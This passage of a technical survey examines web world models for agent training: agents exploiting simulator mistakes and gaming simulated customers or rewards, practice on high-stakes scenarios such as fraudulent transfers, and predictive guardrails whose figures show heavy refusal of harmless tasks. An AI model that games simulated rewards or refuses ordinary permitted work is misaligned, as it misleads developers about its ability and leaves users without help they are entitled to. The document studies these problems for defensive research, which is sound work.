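| 0.03 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.1 |

If a shop declines 3% of orders and its world model never declines a card, the model's worst error is at least 0.03. At that error and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the guarantee covers less than two steps. Covering the nine steps of the shoe purchase would require a worst error below about 0.0007.

The worst error, $\delta$, also doesn't depend on how often the situation occurs. If the model accepts an expired card on one page where the real shop would certainly refuse it, $\delta$ is 1 and the guarantee is nearly useless, even if every other prediction is perfect. DynaWeb's world model got some new pages completely wrong, so its $\delta$ is presumably close to 1. Because the formula covers the worst case, an agent may plan much further without trouble, but the guarantee is too weak to be useful for current web world models.

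The tolerance can also hide a serious loss, because a pair counts as exploitable only if both margins exceed it. In the checkout example, the model rates ordering at once 5 points above checking, but ordering at once actually lowers the customer's success rate by 20 points compared with checking. At a tolerance of 5 points, this pair doesn't count as exploitable. A developer who cares about bad purchases should therefore look at the real loss as well as whether a model passes this test.

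### Games and robots

The best-known example of exploitation is the Doom agent that Ha and Schmidhuber trained in a learned simulation. When the simulation had little randomness, the agent found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from shooting. It survived for over 2,000 time steps on average in the simulation but for fewer than 200 in the real game, no better than acting at random. Adding randomness made the simulation harder, and an agent trained there survived for about 900 steps in the simulation but for about 1,100 in the real game.

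A developer choosing by simulated score would have picked the first controller. The simulated monsters that failed to shoot are like a simulated bank that never declines a card. In both cases, the agent avoids a threat because the model stops generating it.

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, found that policies for simulated robot control also exploited regions where the world model had too little training data, which made training unstable. They instead trained each policy on several world models learned from the same experience. The models tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce, so a policy can't rely on one model's mistake. Training stopped when the policy no longer improved in enough of the models. The method needed much less experience in the actual environment than methods without a world model.

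### Optimistic bias in web world models

Xiao and colleagues report that WebWorld generates overly optimistic outcomes that cater to the agent's action. They call this sycophancy and warn that it could interfere with learning a robust policy. They give no rate when describing this limitation, so it isn't clear how often WebWorld shows an action succeeding when a real site would refuse it.

A bias toward predicting that the agent's action succeeds is likely to be the harmful kind, because it rewards trying things. If an agent books a flight without entering a passport number and the model predicts a booking confirmation, filling in the form carefully has no advantage over rushing through it. An agent that stops to ask the user for the number takes longer and may get a lower score. The bias probably comes partly from training sets that keep only successful task runs. It may also come from the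 underlying language model, whose training text may contain far more descriptions of completed orders than of failed ones.

DynaWeb adds a second weakness in that nothing outside the simulation checks the result. The reward comes from what Ding and colleagues call model-based self-assessment, a judgement based only on the predicted pages. The session also ends early if the world model generates a final page.

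If the world model responds to a refused payment with a thank-you page, the session can end there, before the agent opens the order history, which might not contain the order. A better judge wouldn't help much, because the false page would mislead it even if the agent did nothing deceptive.

Ding and colleagues attribute the poor result of training on simulated sessions alone to invented content and compounding errors. Agents exploiting the simulator's mistakes could produce the same result, but so could random errors that make the reward less informative. Telling the two apart would require comparing the agents' success rates in simulation and on real sites. If exploitation is the cause, success in simulation should keep rising while success on real sites stalls or falls. The paper reports the agents' success on WebArena and WebVoyager but doesn't compare it with their success in simulation.

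The papers on WebWorld and DynaWeb don't measure exploitation directly, though other groups may have. Doing so would mean testing one policy in the real environment at intervals while it trains in a web world model. Replay tests of text environments come closest. They show that many simulated successes can be false, but they don't track whether training makes an agent seek out false successes.

### Training against a simulated user

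In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) run the missing experiment on a related kind of simulator. They train customer-service agents to handle requests such as booking travel or changing an order. A real database rejects actions that break the rules, but a language model plays the customer. An agent can learn phrases that get extra hints or favourable replies from this particular simulated customer, a problem the team calls user-simulator hacking.

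Two copies of a 32-billion-parameter agent trained with a customer simulated by DeepSeek-V3.2. The only difference was the customer's temperature, which sets how random its replies are. It was 0.1 for one agent, making the replies very predictable, and 1.0 for the other. The agent with the predictable customer earned higher rewards and improved faster.

Both agents were then tested on a separate benchmark, once with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer and once with GPT-4.1. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the agent trained on predictable replies kept its high scores throughout training. With GPT-4.1, its score on retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained with the more varied customer held steady or improved, and eventually overtook it.

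This matches the definition of exploitation fairly well. Between step 700 and the end of training, the agent got no worse with the original customer but much worse with a different one. Testing an agent in the simulator it was trained in can therefore completely hide the problem.

The result is limited because GPT-4.1 is also a simulated customer and the experiment compares only two training runs. Zeng and colleagues infer the exploitation mainly from the curves. The agent may instead have become too used to DeepSeek-V3.2's way of writing without manipulating it, although a real customer would be badly served either way.

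Agents often need a customer's approval before taking a consequential action, so it matters if they learn to exploit the simulated customer. One of the team's sample rulebooks, for a corporate travel agent, requires the agent to summarise every booking or cancellation and get an explicit "yes". An agent that has learned which wording reliably gets a "yes" from a simulated customer can satisfy this rule even if the customer hasn't understood the charge.

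### A result that points the other way

Some agents that train against a language-model simulator may not learn to exploit its mistakes. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained models to write plans for earning points under simulated regulations, such as rules on airline tickets or drug patents. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each plan, identified its actions and calculated the score. A plan could therefore score well by exploiting a flaw in the rules or a flaw in the simulator. The trained models rediscovered many loopholes that regulators had closed in reality.

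To test this, the team collected 441 pairs of plans written for the same prompt, one that had scored points and one that had not. They asked the policy model which plan the simulator would score higher, presenting each pair in both orders. The policy model was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. Its accuracy was 66.0% when the successful plan came first and 41.5% when it came second, so its answers mostly reflected a tendency to pick the first plan.

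Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the strategies exploit the rules rather than the simulator's preferences. The evidence is weak because reinforcement learning repeats whatever scored well, even if the policy can't predict the score. The Doom controller, for example, benefited when the monsters stopped shooting, though it could not have explained why they stopped. A stronger test would score the same plans with a different simulator, as Zeng and colleagues did with their customers.

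The two studies also differ in how long the agents trained. The main runs in the rulebook experiments had 10 training iterations and 60 plans per environment, whereas the customer-service agent began to decline after hundreds of steps. A policy may need a long time to learn a simulator's quirks, so a short test of training in a web world model could look safe even if a longer run would not be.

The simulator also made small errors that a policy could exploit. Human annotators accepted the simulator's interpretation of a plan's actions in 89.8% of their judgements, and in 85.9% of judgements on plans for which it had recorded at least one action.

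### Remedies and their evidence

Several remedies exist, but most of the evidence for them comes from robots, games and simulated customers.

Suppose the five world models in an ensemble estimate success rates of 95%, 94%, 91%, 78% and 72% for the agent that orders at once. The average is 86%, below the 90% for the agent that checks, so the ensemble selects the right agent. This works only if the models make different mistakes. If none of their training data contain a wrong total, all five may estimate 95%. Web world models built on the same language model would probably make many of the same mistakes, so ensembles built on different language models would be more promising. Running several models also takes a lot of compute, since DynaWeb's world model has 120 billion parameters.

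**Penalties for uncertainty.** A developer can measure the disagreement $u$ between the models about a page and subtract it from the reward:

$$\tilde r = r - \lambda u$$

where $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent becomes. MOReL (2020), a method for learning from recorded data, is stricter. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes it, MOReL sends the agent to a dead end whenever a transition is too uncertain, and it comes with strong guarantees about the resulting policy. The drawback for web agents is that purchases and deletions are rare in the recordings, so these are the pages where the models would be most uncertain. With a high penalty, the agent learns never to buy anything. This could be acceptable for account deletion, but it would be useless for a shopping assistant. A penalty also does nothing when all the models are confidently wrong.

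The most relevant evidence on varied simulators is the more random customer in *LOGIGEN* and the randomness in the Doom simulation. Zeng and colleagues suggest going further by using several language models to play customers, varying the customers' personalities and including customers who interrupt.

Sampling temperature directly affects how often a world model refuses an action. Suppose the model gives "Payment declined" a probability of 3% and "Thank you for your order" 97%, and the choice depends on a single token. The temperature $T$ changes the odds of a refusal from $0.03/0.97$ to $(0.03/0.97)^{1/T}$. At a temperature of 1, the model still declines 3% of payments. At 0.1, the odds fall to about one in a thousand trillion, so the model almost never declines a payment even if it learned the right refusal rate. At 2, it declines about 15%, which is far too many. Developers should be careful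 with the low temperatures that make generated pages look tidy. But a higher temperature can't restore an outcome that the model gives almost no probability.

A developer can base rewards on a check that the agent can't influence instead of on self-assessment. In *LOGIGEN*, a program compares the final database with the correct one, row by row, so a convincing conversation earns no reward. The training method also penalises single steps that move the database away from the target, even in sessions that end well. This would help with accidental purchases, but the formula caps the measured distance at its starting value. If a task requires one order and the agent first orders the wrong shoes, the distance can't rise, so that step has no penalty, though the session still counts as a failure. The same mistake after the correct order would be penalised in full.

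The agent trained on predictable replies exploited its simulated customer even though its reward came from the database. Checking database records removes one weakness but doesn't make the rest of the simulation reliable. It also requires a sandbox, because a web world model has no database to check.

Adding real recorded sessions to the training clearly helped DynaWeb. In the checkout example, though, recordings of careful agents show only that checking works. They don't show that ordering without checking fails, so they don't correct the model's false 95% estimate.

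Retraining the world model on the policy's own behaviour addresses the cause of exploitation. When the policy starts ordering at once, its real sessions show a 30% failure rate. A world model retrained on those sessions should learn to generate wrong totals, which would remove the advantage of ordering at once. WebEvolver retrains its world model this way, but its reported gain doesn't show how much exploitation the retraining prevented. The theorem also implies that a corrected model will usually have another exploitable pair of policies, so one round of retraining isn't enough.

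In a resettable sandbox, each round requires no real purchases, and the same sandbox can test every saved version of the policy. A developer can stop training when success in the sandbox begins to fall, regardless of the simulated score. A similar check with a second customer would have stopped training at around step 650 for the agent that Zeng and colleagues trained with predictable replies.

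## Can a world model generate rare, high-stakes pages for practice?

Collected data contain few bank transfers, bulk deletions or account closures. Testing such actions live is also awkward, because a developer can close a given account only once and money sent to the wrong person may be impossible to recover. *Qwen-AgentWorld* lists irreversible operations among its reasons for simulating, along with private systems that outsiders can't run.

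A world model can generate rare, high-stakes pages on request, but there is much less evidence on whether practising on them makes an agent more careful.

### Building a practice session

Suppose a developer wants an agent to practise paying an invoice by bank transfer. The developer starts by writing down the scenario, including facts that no page will show:

```
task:    pay Harlow Plumbing's invoice for 1,840.00
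email:   the invoice gives an account ending 9915
bank:    saved payee "Harlow Plumbing", account ending 2207
hidden:  9915 belongs to a fraudster;
         the bank can't recall a payment once it is sent
safe:    ask the user before paying 9915
```

This example is invented, but the Qwen team's prompts for simulating software tools have a similar structure. They contain the starting setup, a summary of hidden facts such as database contents and permission settings, and instructions on how the simulator should respond at each turn.

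Next, the developer needs to generate the pages. *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes UI-Simulator, in which a language model writes each new page in three passes: a short overview, a draft in ordinary language, and a structured list of elements with positions. In *MirrorGuard* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary program instead produces the description of the screen from a structured record of the open windows and files. This kind of program suits a bank transfer better because it copies the account number exactly, whereas a language model might write 2270 for 2207.

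The simulator then has to respond to the agent's actions. In MirrorGuard's simulation, a language model works out what each action does and updates the record, and a file stays in the record until the agent deletes it. UI-Simulator uses fixed rules for typing, scrolling and going back. Going back restores an earlier page, so an agent that went back to its account page after a transfer would probably see the old balance.

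The simulator also has to track that account 9915 belongs to a fraudster without revealing this to the agent. If it adds a warning banner that a real bank wouldn't show, the exercise becomes too easy. The Qwen team saw its world model address a similar problem when simulating web search. In its reasoning, the model checked that the results didn't reveal the answer the agent was looking for.

The developer then labels the safe behaviour. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes completing an ordinary task, avoiding a hazard and carrying on, and refusing when no safe way exists. For MirrorGuard, a judging model marks the agent's reasoning at each step as secure or insecure, and a language model rewrites the insecure reasoning. In the rewritten version, the agent stops and asks when it faces an irreversible system operation, and refuses when it faces illegal content.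 The judge agreed with people on 99.3% of 500 sampled cases.

The invoice scenario also needs a harmless twin, in which the email and the bank both give account 2207 and the agent should simply pay. Without it, an agent can do well by querying every transfer. Kang and colleagues build such pairs by adding a hazard to an ordinary task while keeping the user's request and the test of success the same. They define the reward for a session $\tau$ as

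$$r(\tau) = r_c(\tau)\, r_s(\tau)$$

where $r_c$, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the task the agent completed, and $r_s$ is 1 if the agent never triggered the hazard and 0 otherwise. An agent that asks the user and then pays 2207 earns 1. Giving up earns 0, but so does paying the fraudster, so this reward has the same weakness as DynaWeb's.

In the last step, Wang and colleagues remove implausible sessions, keeping only those in which the actions target valid elements and meaningfully change the page, and the stated reasoning matches each action. These rules don't test whether a real bank would behave as the simulated one does. A developer could check this for a common page by comparing the prediction with a recording, but there may be no recording of a rare page.

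Kang and colleagues test the automatic checker instead. It must give 0 to the starting state, 1 to a correct result and less than 1 to each of several realistic mistakes. For the invoice, the mistakes could include paying the wrong account, paying twice and leaving the transfer as a draft. This stops those mistakes from earning full reward, but it doesn't make the bank more realistic.

### Steering the simulator

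UI-Simulator prompts GPT-4o-mini, a general language model, instead of training a world model. GPT-4o-mini has to rely on what it learned about websites in pretraining, but developers can add retrieval, as in DreamGym. Wang and colleagues used 1,647 recorded transitions from WebArena's sites and 683 from AndroidWorld's apps.

Developers can also direct the simulator towards the agent's weaknesses:

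1. Take tasks that the agent hasn't trained on, and treat a teacher model's action at each step as correct.
2. Measure the agent's loss against those actions, and average it over the task.
3. Drop the easiest and hardest quarter of the tasks.
4. Generate variants of the rest, such as "search slippers" from "search running shoes".

The table gives success rates in percent. The agents are small open models, one for each benchmark.

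| Training | WebArena | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.34 | 0.0 |
| OS-Genesis, real sessions | 6.16 | 9.1 |
| UI-Simulator | 6.28 | 8.6 |
| UI-Simulator with retrieval | 6.40 | 12.9 |
| UI-Simulator with retrieval and targeting | 7.14 | 13.4 |

These success rates are low, and the gap between 6.16% and 6.40% is only two of WebArena's 812 tasks. Wang and colleagues also collected sessions from the real test sites by the same procedure, and training on a similar number of those gave only 4.31%. They attribute the difference partly to access, because an agent can't reach account pages without a login, and settings pages look much alike when there are only a few user accounts. The simulator has neither limit, which is a good reason to use it to generate account pages, although the experiment didn't test high-stakes tasks separately.

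Training on varied pages may also help agents on unfamiliar sites. When Wang and colleagues shuffled WebArena's page layouts, the success rate of the agent trained with the basic simulator fell from 6.28% to 5.54%, while the OS-Genesis agent's fell from 6.16% to 4.43%.

As built, though, UI-Simulator avoids rare pages. Wang and colleagues prompt it for tasks that users commonly perform and have it keep only the most common ones. That prompt would be easy to change, but they look for the agent's weaknesses by ranking tasks by average loss, which could still miss a dangerous click. Suppose a transfer takes nine steps. The agent agrees with the teacher on eight (a loss of 0.2 each) and strongly disagrees on whether to confirm (a loss of 3). The average is 0.51, lower than for a task with a loss of 0.6 at every step. A developer who wants a cautious agent could rank tasks by the loss on the consequential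 click alone.

### Choosing the outcome

Qwen-AgentWorld lets developers control what happens more directly. In one published example, the simulated computer has only 2 GB of free disk space, and the world model is instructed to let a software package download fully, fail to unpack it with a particular error, and still list the downloaded file afterwards. A similar instruction could make a simulated bank accept the transfer form, reject the payment because of a daily limit, and leave the balance unchanged. This would supply examples of rejected payments, which collected data lack.

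The Qwen team tested such instructions by training the same agent with and without them. The table gives scores in percent on two sets of multi-step tasks that use real software.

| Practice | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| Simulation without control instructions | 31.5 | 24.6 |
| Simulation with control instructions | 36.1 | 33.8 |

Practice had little effect unless it included injected errors, missing results and partial failures. The gains varied by task type. Within MCPMark, success rose from 28.6% to 47.6% on database tasks and from 33.3% to 38.1% on tasks using WebArena's sites, but stayed at zero on browser automation tasks. Controlling simulated outcomes may matter less for agents that click through pages than for agents that call tools, or the simulator may be worse at simulating pages.

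The team also generated about 4,000 practice environments for OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. It reduced each of a small number of real sessions to a starting state and a user request, then varied the starting states, reworded the requests, changed their difficulty and combined several goals into one task. Each task had its own rubric, which described the required end state and supplied the reward. Practice in these environments, in sessions of up to 50 turns, produced the gains of 4.3 points on Claw-Eval and 7.1 on QwenClawBench. Neither overall score shows whether the agent became more careful.

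A reward based on the end state also misses harm done along the way. Kang and colleagues therefore check for hazards after every step and label the whole session unsafe if the agent triggers one, even if it later undoes the damage.

The Qwen team found that practice became less useful when the world model's starting state wasn't detailed enough. For a bank transfer, that state would need to include limits, processing times and the rules for recalling a payment. A developer would have to get these from the bank or its published terms.

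### Do the pages look right?

Wang and colleagues had three annotators with computer science degrees rate 40 sessions from each version of UI-Simulator. On web tasks, the annotators judged the pages and transitions reasonable in 87.5% of sessions without retrieval and 95.2% with it. On Android tasks, retrieval made little difference (88.8% and 87.3%).

The published failures would matter on a payment page. In one, the agent opened a list of all forums from a page about deep learning, and the simulator filled the list with deep-learning topics. In another, the agent searched for "Byte Blaze", but the simulator copied the search results from the retrieved example. Similar copying on a bank's site could put a payee from an old recording on the confirmation page. An agent that checks the payee would then notice a mismatch the developer hadn't planned, and the label for that session would be wrong.

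Annotators can recognize a checkout button in a map app as a mistake, but they are less likely to know whether a particular bank lets customers cancel a transfer. If the simulator added a "Cancel transfer" button that always worked, the page would look plausible, and the agent would learn that transfers are easy to undo.

But pages can be useful without matching the real world. The Qwen team trained search agents on fictional facts, such as a 2029 smartphone market with invented models, and the smaller agent's score on a real search benchmark rose from 34.0 to 50.3. The team chose fictional facts partly so that the agent couldn't mistake them for real ones. Developers could likewise set high-stakes practice at invented banks, so that an agent doesn't learn false rules about a real one.

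### Does practice change what agents do?

In WebWorld's impact statement, Xiao and colleagues write that training in simulation lets agents explore without unintended purchases, form submissions or changes to data. In their lay summary, they compare WebWorld to a flight simulator in which an assistant can "safely rehearse millions of tasks". The impact statement also includes their advice to add safety checks before high-stakes use. That advice concerns how the trained agent behaves, which safe practice doesn't guarantee. An agent that has made 10,000 simulated transfers without losing anyone's money may be no more careful with a real one.

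An agent can become more capable without becoming much more careful. Kang and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion parameters on successful desktop sessions. Its success rate on OSWorld, a set of tasks on real desktop software, rose from 41.8% to 49.0%. On OS-BLIND, where harmless-sounding requests lead to harm in a risky setting, it avoided the harm in only 6.7% of cases, up from 5.0%.

The clearest sign that training in a simulator can teach a habit of checking comes from the Qwen team's search agents. The team made the simulated search engine omit the full answer from its result snippets, so the agent had to open pages. During training, the number of pages it opened per session rose from about 2.5 to 4.0. For an identical agent trained with a real search engine, the number fell to about 1.5. A simulated bank could similarly show the full account number only on a details page, so the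 agent must open that page before paying. But opening a web page is harmless, and the agents in this experiment never had to decide whether to stop.

Simulating risky actions for safety research predates web world models. In ToolEmu (2023), a language model simulates the tools an agent calls, so the agent can attempt a dangerous action without real consequences. In later work on MirrorGuard, Zhang and colleagues tested Think Twice, a model that corrects an agent's reasoning and was trained on agent-safety data such as ToolEmu's. It wrongly refused an average of 62.4% of harmless desktop tasks across six agents, which shows that training on tool calls can transfer poorly to graphical interfaces.

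MirrorGuard is also a separate model that corrects an agent's reasoning, but Zhang and colleagues trained it on simulated desktop sessions. They generated 1,288 risky scenarios, which produced 24,383 training examples. About 39% of these contained secure reasoning from harmless tasks, to keep the model from learning to refuse everything. The model trained only on text descriptions of screens but was tested on real screenshots. The table gives the results for one of the agents, UI-TARS, in percent. Lower is better in every column.

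| Protection | Unsafe on OS-Harm | Unsafe on RiOSWorld | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.5 | – |
| General model with the same instructions | 10.9 | 48.4 | 2.6 |
| GuardAgent, which blocks actions | 16.4 | 53.9 | 20.5 |
| Think Twice | 33.6 | 50.6 | 84.6 |
| MirrorGuard | 1.8 | 13.0 | 5.1 |

This is good evidence that safety training in a text simulation can transfer to real screens. It is weaker evidence about high-stakes practice for agents, because the agent learned nothing and goes back to its old behaviour without the corrector. The two benchmarks also focus heavily on malicious requests, deceptive pop-ups and planted instructions, although OS-Harm includes harmful mistakes on ordinary tasks.

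The over-caution figures come from only 39 harmless tasks. When used with UI-TARS, MirrorGuard refused two of them, so its true refusal rate on such tasks could plausibly be as high as 17%. A needless question that doesn't end the task wouldn't count as a refusal, but a user paying ten invoices would notice being asked one for each.

Kang and colleagues measured the downside of caution more directly, by varying the agent's own training data. They used running desktop software instead of a world model. In the next table, "safe continuation" means sessions in which the agent avoided a hazard and still finished the task.

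| Added to the ordinary sessions | OSWorld tasks completed | Harm avoided on OS-BLIND |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Safe continuation | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| More refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| Safe continuation and refusals | 49.7% | 66.3% |

A small number of refusals had a large effect. The full dataset contains 81 among 2,740 sessions, all curated by hand. Adding more refusals didn't prevent more harm, and it lowered task success by about five points. A developer who generates thousands of fraudulent transfers because they are easy to produce could make an agent worse at ordinary work without making it safer.

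Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the measure of avoided harm is flawed, because an agent scores the same whether it refuses, avoids the hazard or fails to finish. Further reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks raised task success to 54.2% and slightly lowered avoided harm, from 66.3% to 64.3%, so developers should measure caution again after any later training.

An agent taught to recognize a problem may still go ahead with a harmful action. In *SEAM* (2026), agents handle an emailed request that ends with confirming a form. The tasks come in pairs, one harmful and one harmless, and a fact about the person concerned can make confirming harmful. Agents with extended reasoning often connected the relevant facts but confirmed anyway. Asking them directly whether to proceed or stop reduced harmful confirmations by only 11.5 percentage points, and by 5.3 points for agents without extended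 reasoning.

The agents answered "stop" in 29–45% of harmful tasks when the fact was on the record in front of them, but in only 2–14% when they had read it in the email several screens earlier. A generated confirmation page alone would therefore be too easy as practice. In the invoice scenario, the agent should read account number 9915 in the email, then go through several other pages before reaching the "Send" button.

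None of these experiments trains an agent on generated pages for payments, deletions or account closures and then counts its wrong confirmations, needless questions and refusals on a sandboxed site. A direct test would compare three copies of one agent: one with no extra practice, one that practises on generated pairs of scenarios, and one that practises on the same pairs in a sandbox. Each copy would then face 100 fraudulent and 100 correct transfers at a sandboxed bank that none of them has seen. Suppose the copy without practice confirms 60 fraudulent transfers and completes 85 correct ones. If the copy trained on generated pages confirms 20 and completes 40, it has probably learned to avoid transfers rather than to compare account numbers.

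## Does simulating an action before executing it make an agent safer?

Look-ahead predicts an action's result before the agent executes it. Developers first used it to help agents finish more tasks. They have since used it to stop harmful actions, with mixed results.

### Look-ahead for finishing tasks

Look-ahead for web agents began with WMA and WebDreamer in late 2024. WebDreamer's planning method has four steps:

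1. The agent proposes several actions for the current page.
2. A world model describes in words what each action would lead to, for one step or several.
3. A language model scores how well each predicted outcome serves the task.
4. The agent executes the best-scoring action, reads the real page that follows and plans again.

WMA also describes the next page in words to guide the agent's choice. The world model can be a general language model or one trained specifically as a world model, such as Dreamer-7B.

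The scores measure only progress on the task. If a user asks the agent to buy the walking shoes, "Place order" scores highest on the checkout page, even if a box ticked by default also starts a subscription.

Reported gains in task success range from moderate to very small. Look-ahead added about seven points on WebArena in the comparison by Ding and colleagues. WebWorld's predictions raised an agent's MiniWoB++ score from 64.3 to at most 67.5, and GPT-4o gained even less in the office tests by Guan and colleagues.

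Agents may also use the predictions badly. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that agents given a world model as a tool may rarely call it or may misread its predictions, according to *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Forcing the agents to simulate didn't produce consistent gains either.

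### How a predictive guardrail works

A predictive guardrail asks whether an action would break a rule, not whether it would help with the task. In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, slightly simplified, it computes

$$\hat r_t = W(x_t, a_t, \mathcal{P}), \qquad b_t = G(\hat r_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the session so far, $a_t$ the proposed action and $\mathcal{P}$ a set of written safety rules. The world model $W$ returns a forecast $\hat r_t$ of whether the action is risky, which rules it would break and why. The gate $G$ turns the forecast into a decision $b_t$.

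At the checkout, with a rule against starting subscriptions the user hasn't requested, this would go as follows:

1. The agent proposes to click "Place order".
2. The world model predicts that the shop will charge 94.90 and start a monthly delivery subscription.
3. The guardrail compares this with the rules and finds a conflict.
4. It warns the agent, or blocks the click and asks for a different action. The agent unticks the box, and the guardrail checks the next click from scratch.

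A *reactive* guardrail judges the action from the current page, without predicting its result. That is often enough for purchases, because the label "Place order" already describes the action. Prediction should help most when the label is uninformative, such as a "Continue" button that charges the card, or when the harm appears later. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that changes a computer's main Python version to get one project running. The change looks like a harmless upgrade, but other programs depend on the old version, and repairing the damage may require reinstalling the system.

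A guardrail that relies on a world model makes the same errors as that model. It can't predict that a card will be declined if the session looks the same as one where the card works, a problem called state aliasing. A world model biased toward predicting success would also make the guardrail underestimate risk.

### Three designs

SafePred, the guardrail by Chen and colleagues, uses a general language model as its world model. The model receives the accessibility tree, the task, the agent's plan, the rules and up to seven recent steps. It predicts the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effect, such as an obstacle that the agent can't undo. Chen and colleagues have the model describe the long-term effect directly because they consider step-by-step simulation unreliable. A fixed formula converts the list of broken rules into a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent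 receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a set number of attempts.

In *SeerGuard*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for phone apps. The model first checks the user's request and refuses it if it is clearly malicious. Then, for each screenshot and proposed action, it describes the likely next screen in words and labels the action safe or unsafe. A single "unsafe" label ends the task, with no chance for the agent to revise the action.

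SeerGuard's 148,000 training examples include 48,000 questions about the next screen, and most of the rest train it to recognize harm. In one of these harm examples, the user has asked for a white T-shirt from Amazon, and clicking the checkout button is labeled "unsafe" because the payment counts as unauthorized. A guardrail that learns to apply this label will refuse purchases that the user requested.

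*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) predicts compressed states, as PlaNet and Dreamer do. A frozen language model turns the task, the observation and the action into lists of numbers. A small recurrent network then updates its memory of the session, predicts the next compressed state and derives two scores from it. One estimates whether the action is dangerous, and the other whether the session is heading towards danger. DreamGuard then allows, holds or blocks the action. People can't read the predicted state, so a user whose order is blocked can't see what outcome the model predicted.

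The second score learns from targets that shrink with the distance to the first dangerous step $t_{\text{haz}}$. For up to three steps before it, the target is

$$y_t = e^{-(t_{\text{haz}} - t - 1)/1.5}$$

Lin and colleagues describe an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and then creates a public link, which is the dangerous step. The network's target is 0.51 for finding the file and 1 for both moving it and creating the link, so it can give an early warning. This is harder for purchases because the steps before a wrong order, such as opening the checkout, also come before every correct one. The network would have to use the task and the rest of the session to tell the two cases apart.

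| Guardrail | What the world model produces | Response to a risky action | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafePred | Short- and long-term effects in words | The agent revises its plan and action | 1.9 times the tokens and about 3 times the time per task |
| SeerGuard | The next screen in words | The task ends | About 1.7 seconds and 3,400 tokens per step |
| DreamGuard | A list of numbers | The action doesn't run | About 0.025 seconds per check |

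SeerGuard's checks add less time overall than the table suggests. One agent averaged less time per task with SeerGuard (3.35 minutes) than without it (3.49 minutes) because refused tasks end early.

### What simpler guards achieve

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o as the agent on OS-Harm's desktop tasks and on WASP, which plants instructions on pages of a code-hosting site and Reddit. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the agent followed the rules and the percentage it finished.

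| Guard | OS-Harm, rules kept | OS-Harm, finished | WASP, rules kept | WASP, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 22.0 | 54.8 | 63.1 |
| Rules added to the prompt | 92.0 | 17.0 | 89.3 | 61.9 |
| HarmonyGuard (reactive) | 93.0 | 24.0 | 92.9 | 76.2 |
| SafePred | 99.0 | 35.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

HarmonyGuard is the most informative comparison with SafePred, because it ran on the same language model and also gave the agent corrective feedback, but without prediction. The WASP percentages fit a set of 84 tasks, of which the agent kept to the rules in 46 without a guard, 78 with HarmonyGuard and 82 with SafePred. HarmonyGuard therefore added 32 safe tasks, compared with 36 for SafePred. On OS-Harm it added six, compared with 12. SafePred's larger advantage was in task completion, which may come from its plan revisions as much as from its predictions.

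Foresight should matter most when harm is delayed. Chen and colleagues listed 44 OS-Harm tasks with delayed harm, which, judging by their names, include deleting slides, sending a confidential spreadsheet and revoking permissions. The agent followed the rules in 41 of them without a guard, 41 with HarmonyGuard and all 44 with SafePred. Removing long-term prediction from SafePred brought the number back to 41. This is what we would expect if foresight helps, but the difference is only three tasks. With a general safety prompt, the agent also followed the rules in all 44 tasks, but it finished only one.

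In *DreamGuard*'s live test, a GPT-5.1 agent worked on 48 dangerous and 52 harmless cases with mock tools.

| Guard | Dangerous cases handled safely | Harmless cases completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 48 | 49 of 52 |
| SafePred | 20 of 48 | 35 of 52 |
| TS-Guard (reactive) | 32 of 48 | 47 of 52 |
| DreamGuard | 35 of 48 | 47 of 52 |

DreamGuard again beat the best reactive guard by three cases. A separate test on recorded sessions gives better evidence that its prediction helps. When Lin and colleagues had DreamGuard score the current state instead of the predicted next one, it caught almost as many dangerous sessions (76.1% against 77.2%), but its false alarms on safe sessions rose from 9.8% to 25.4%. In this test, prediction mainly reduced interruptions to harmless work, which could affect whether people using a shopping assistant keep the guard on.

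### Safety gained by refusing

A guardrail can reduce harm simply by refusing more often. Yu and colleagues tested SeerGuard on 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk phone tasks from MobileSafetyBench, which covers messaging, web navigation, social media, calendars and finance. They combine the results into scores such as

$$\text{risk cost} = \alpha \cdot \text{HC} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{LR}$$

where HC is the share of high-risk tasks that the agent carried out, LR the share of low-risk tasks that it refused and $\alpha$ the weight on safety. Because they give each score for several weights, the separate rates can be worked out. For GPT-5.1 without a guard, the risk cost is 0.301 at $\alpha = 0.8$ and 0.192 at $\alpha = 0.5$, which gives an HC of about 37% and an LR of about 1%. The table shows the rates calculated this way, in percent, without and with SeerGuard.

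| Agent | High-risk tasks carried out | Low-risk tasks refused | Low-risk tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37 → 13 | 1 → 22 | 92 → 65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46 → 16 | 0 → 26 | 93 → 69 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 43 → 13 | 0 → 17 | 42 → 34 |

SeerGuard prevented roughly two thirds of the harmful completions. Yu and colleagues describe the loss of usability as minimal, but the two stronger agents lost about a quarter of the harmless tasks, and an assistant that refused that many ordinary requests would be hard to use.

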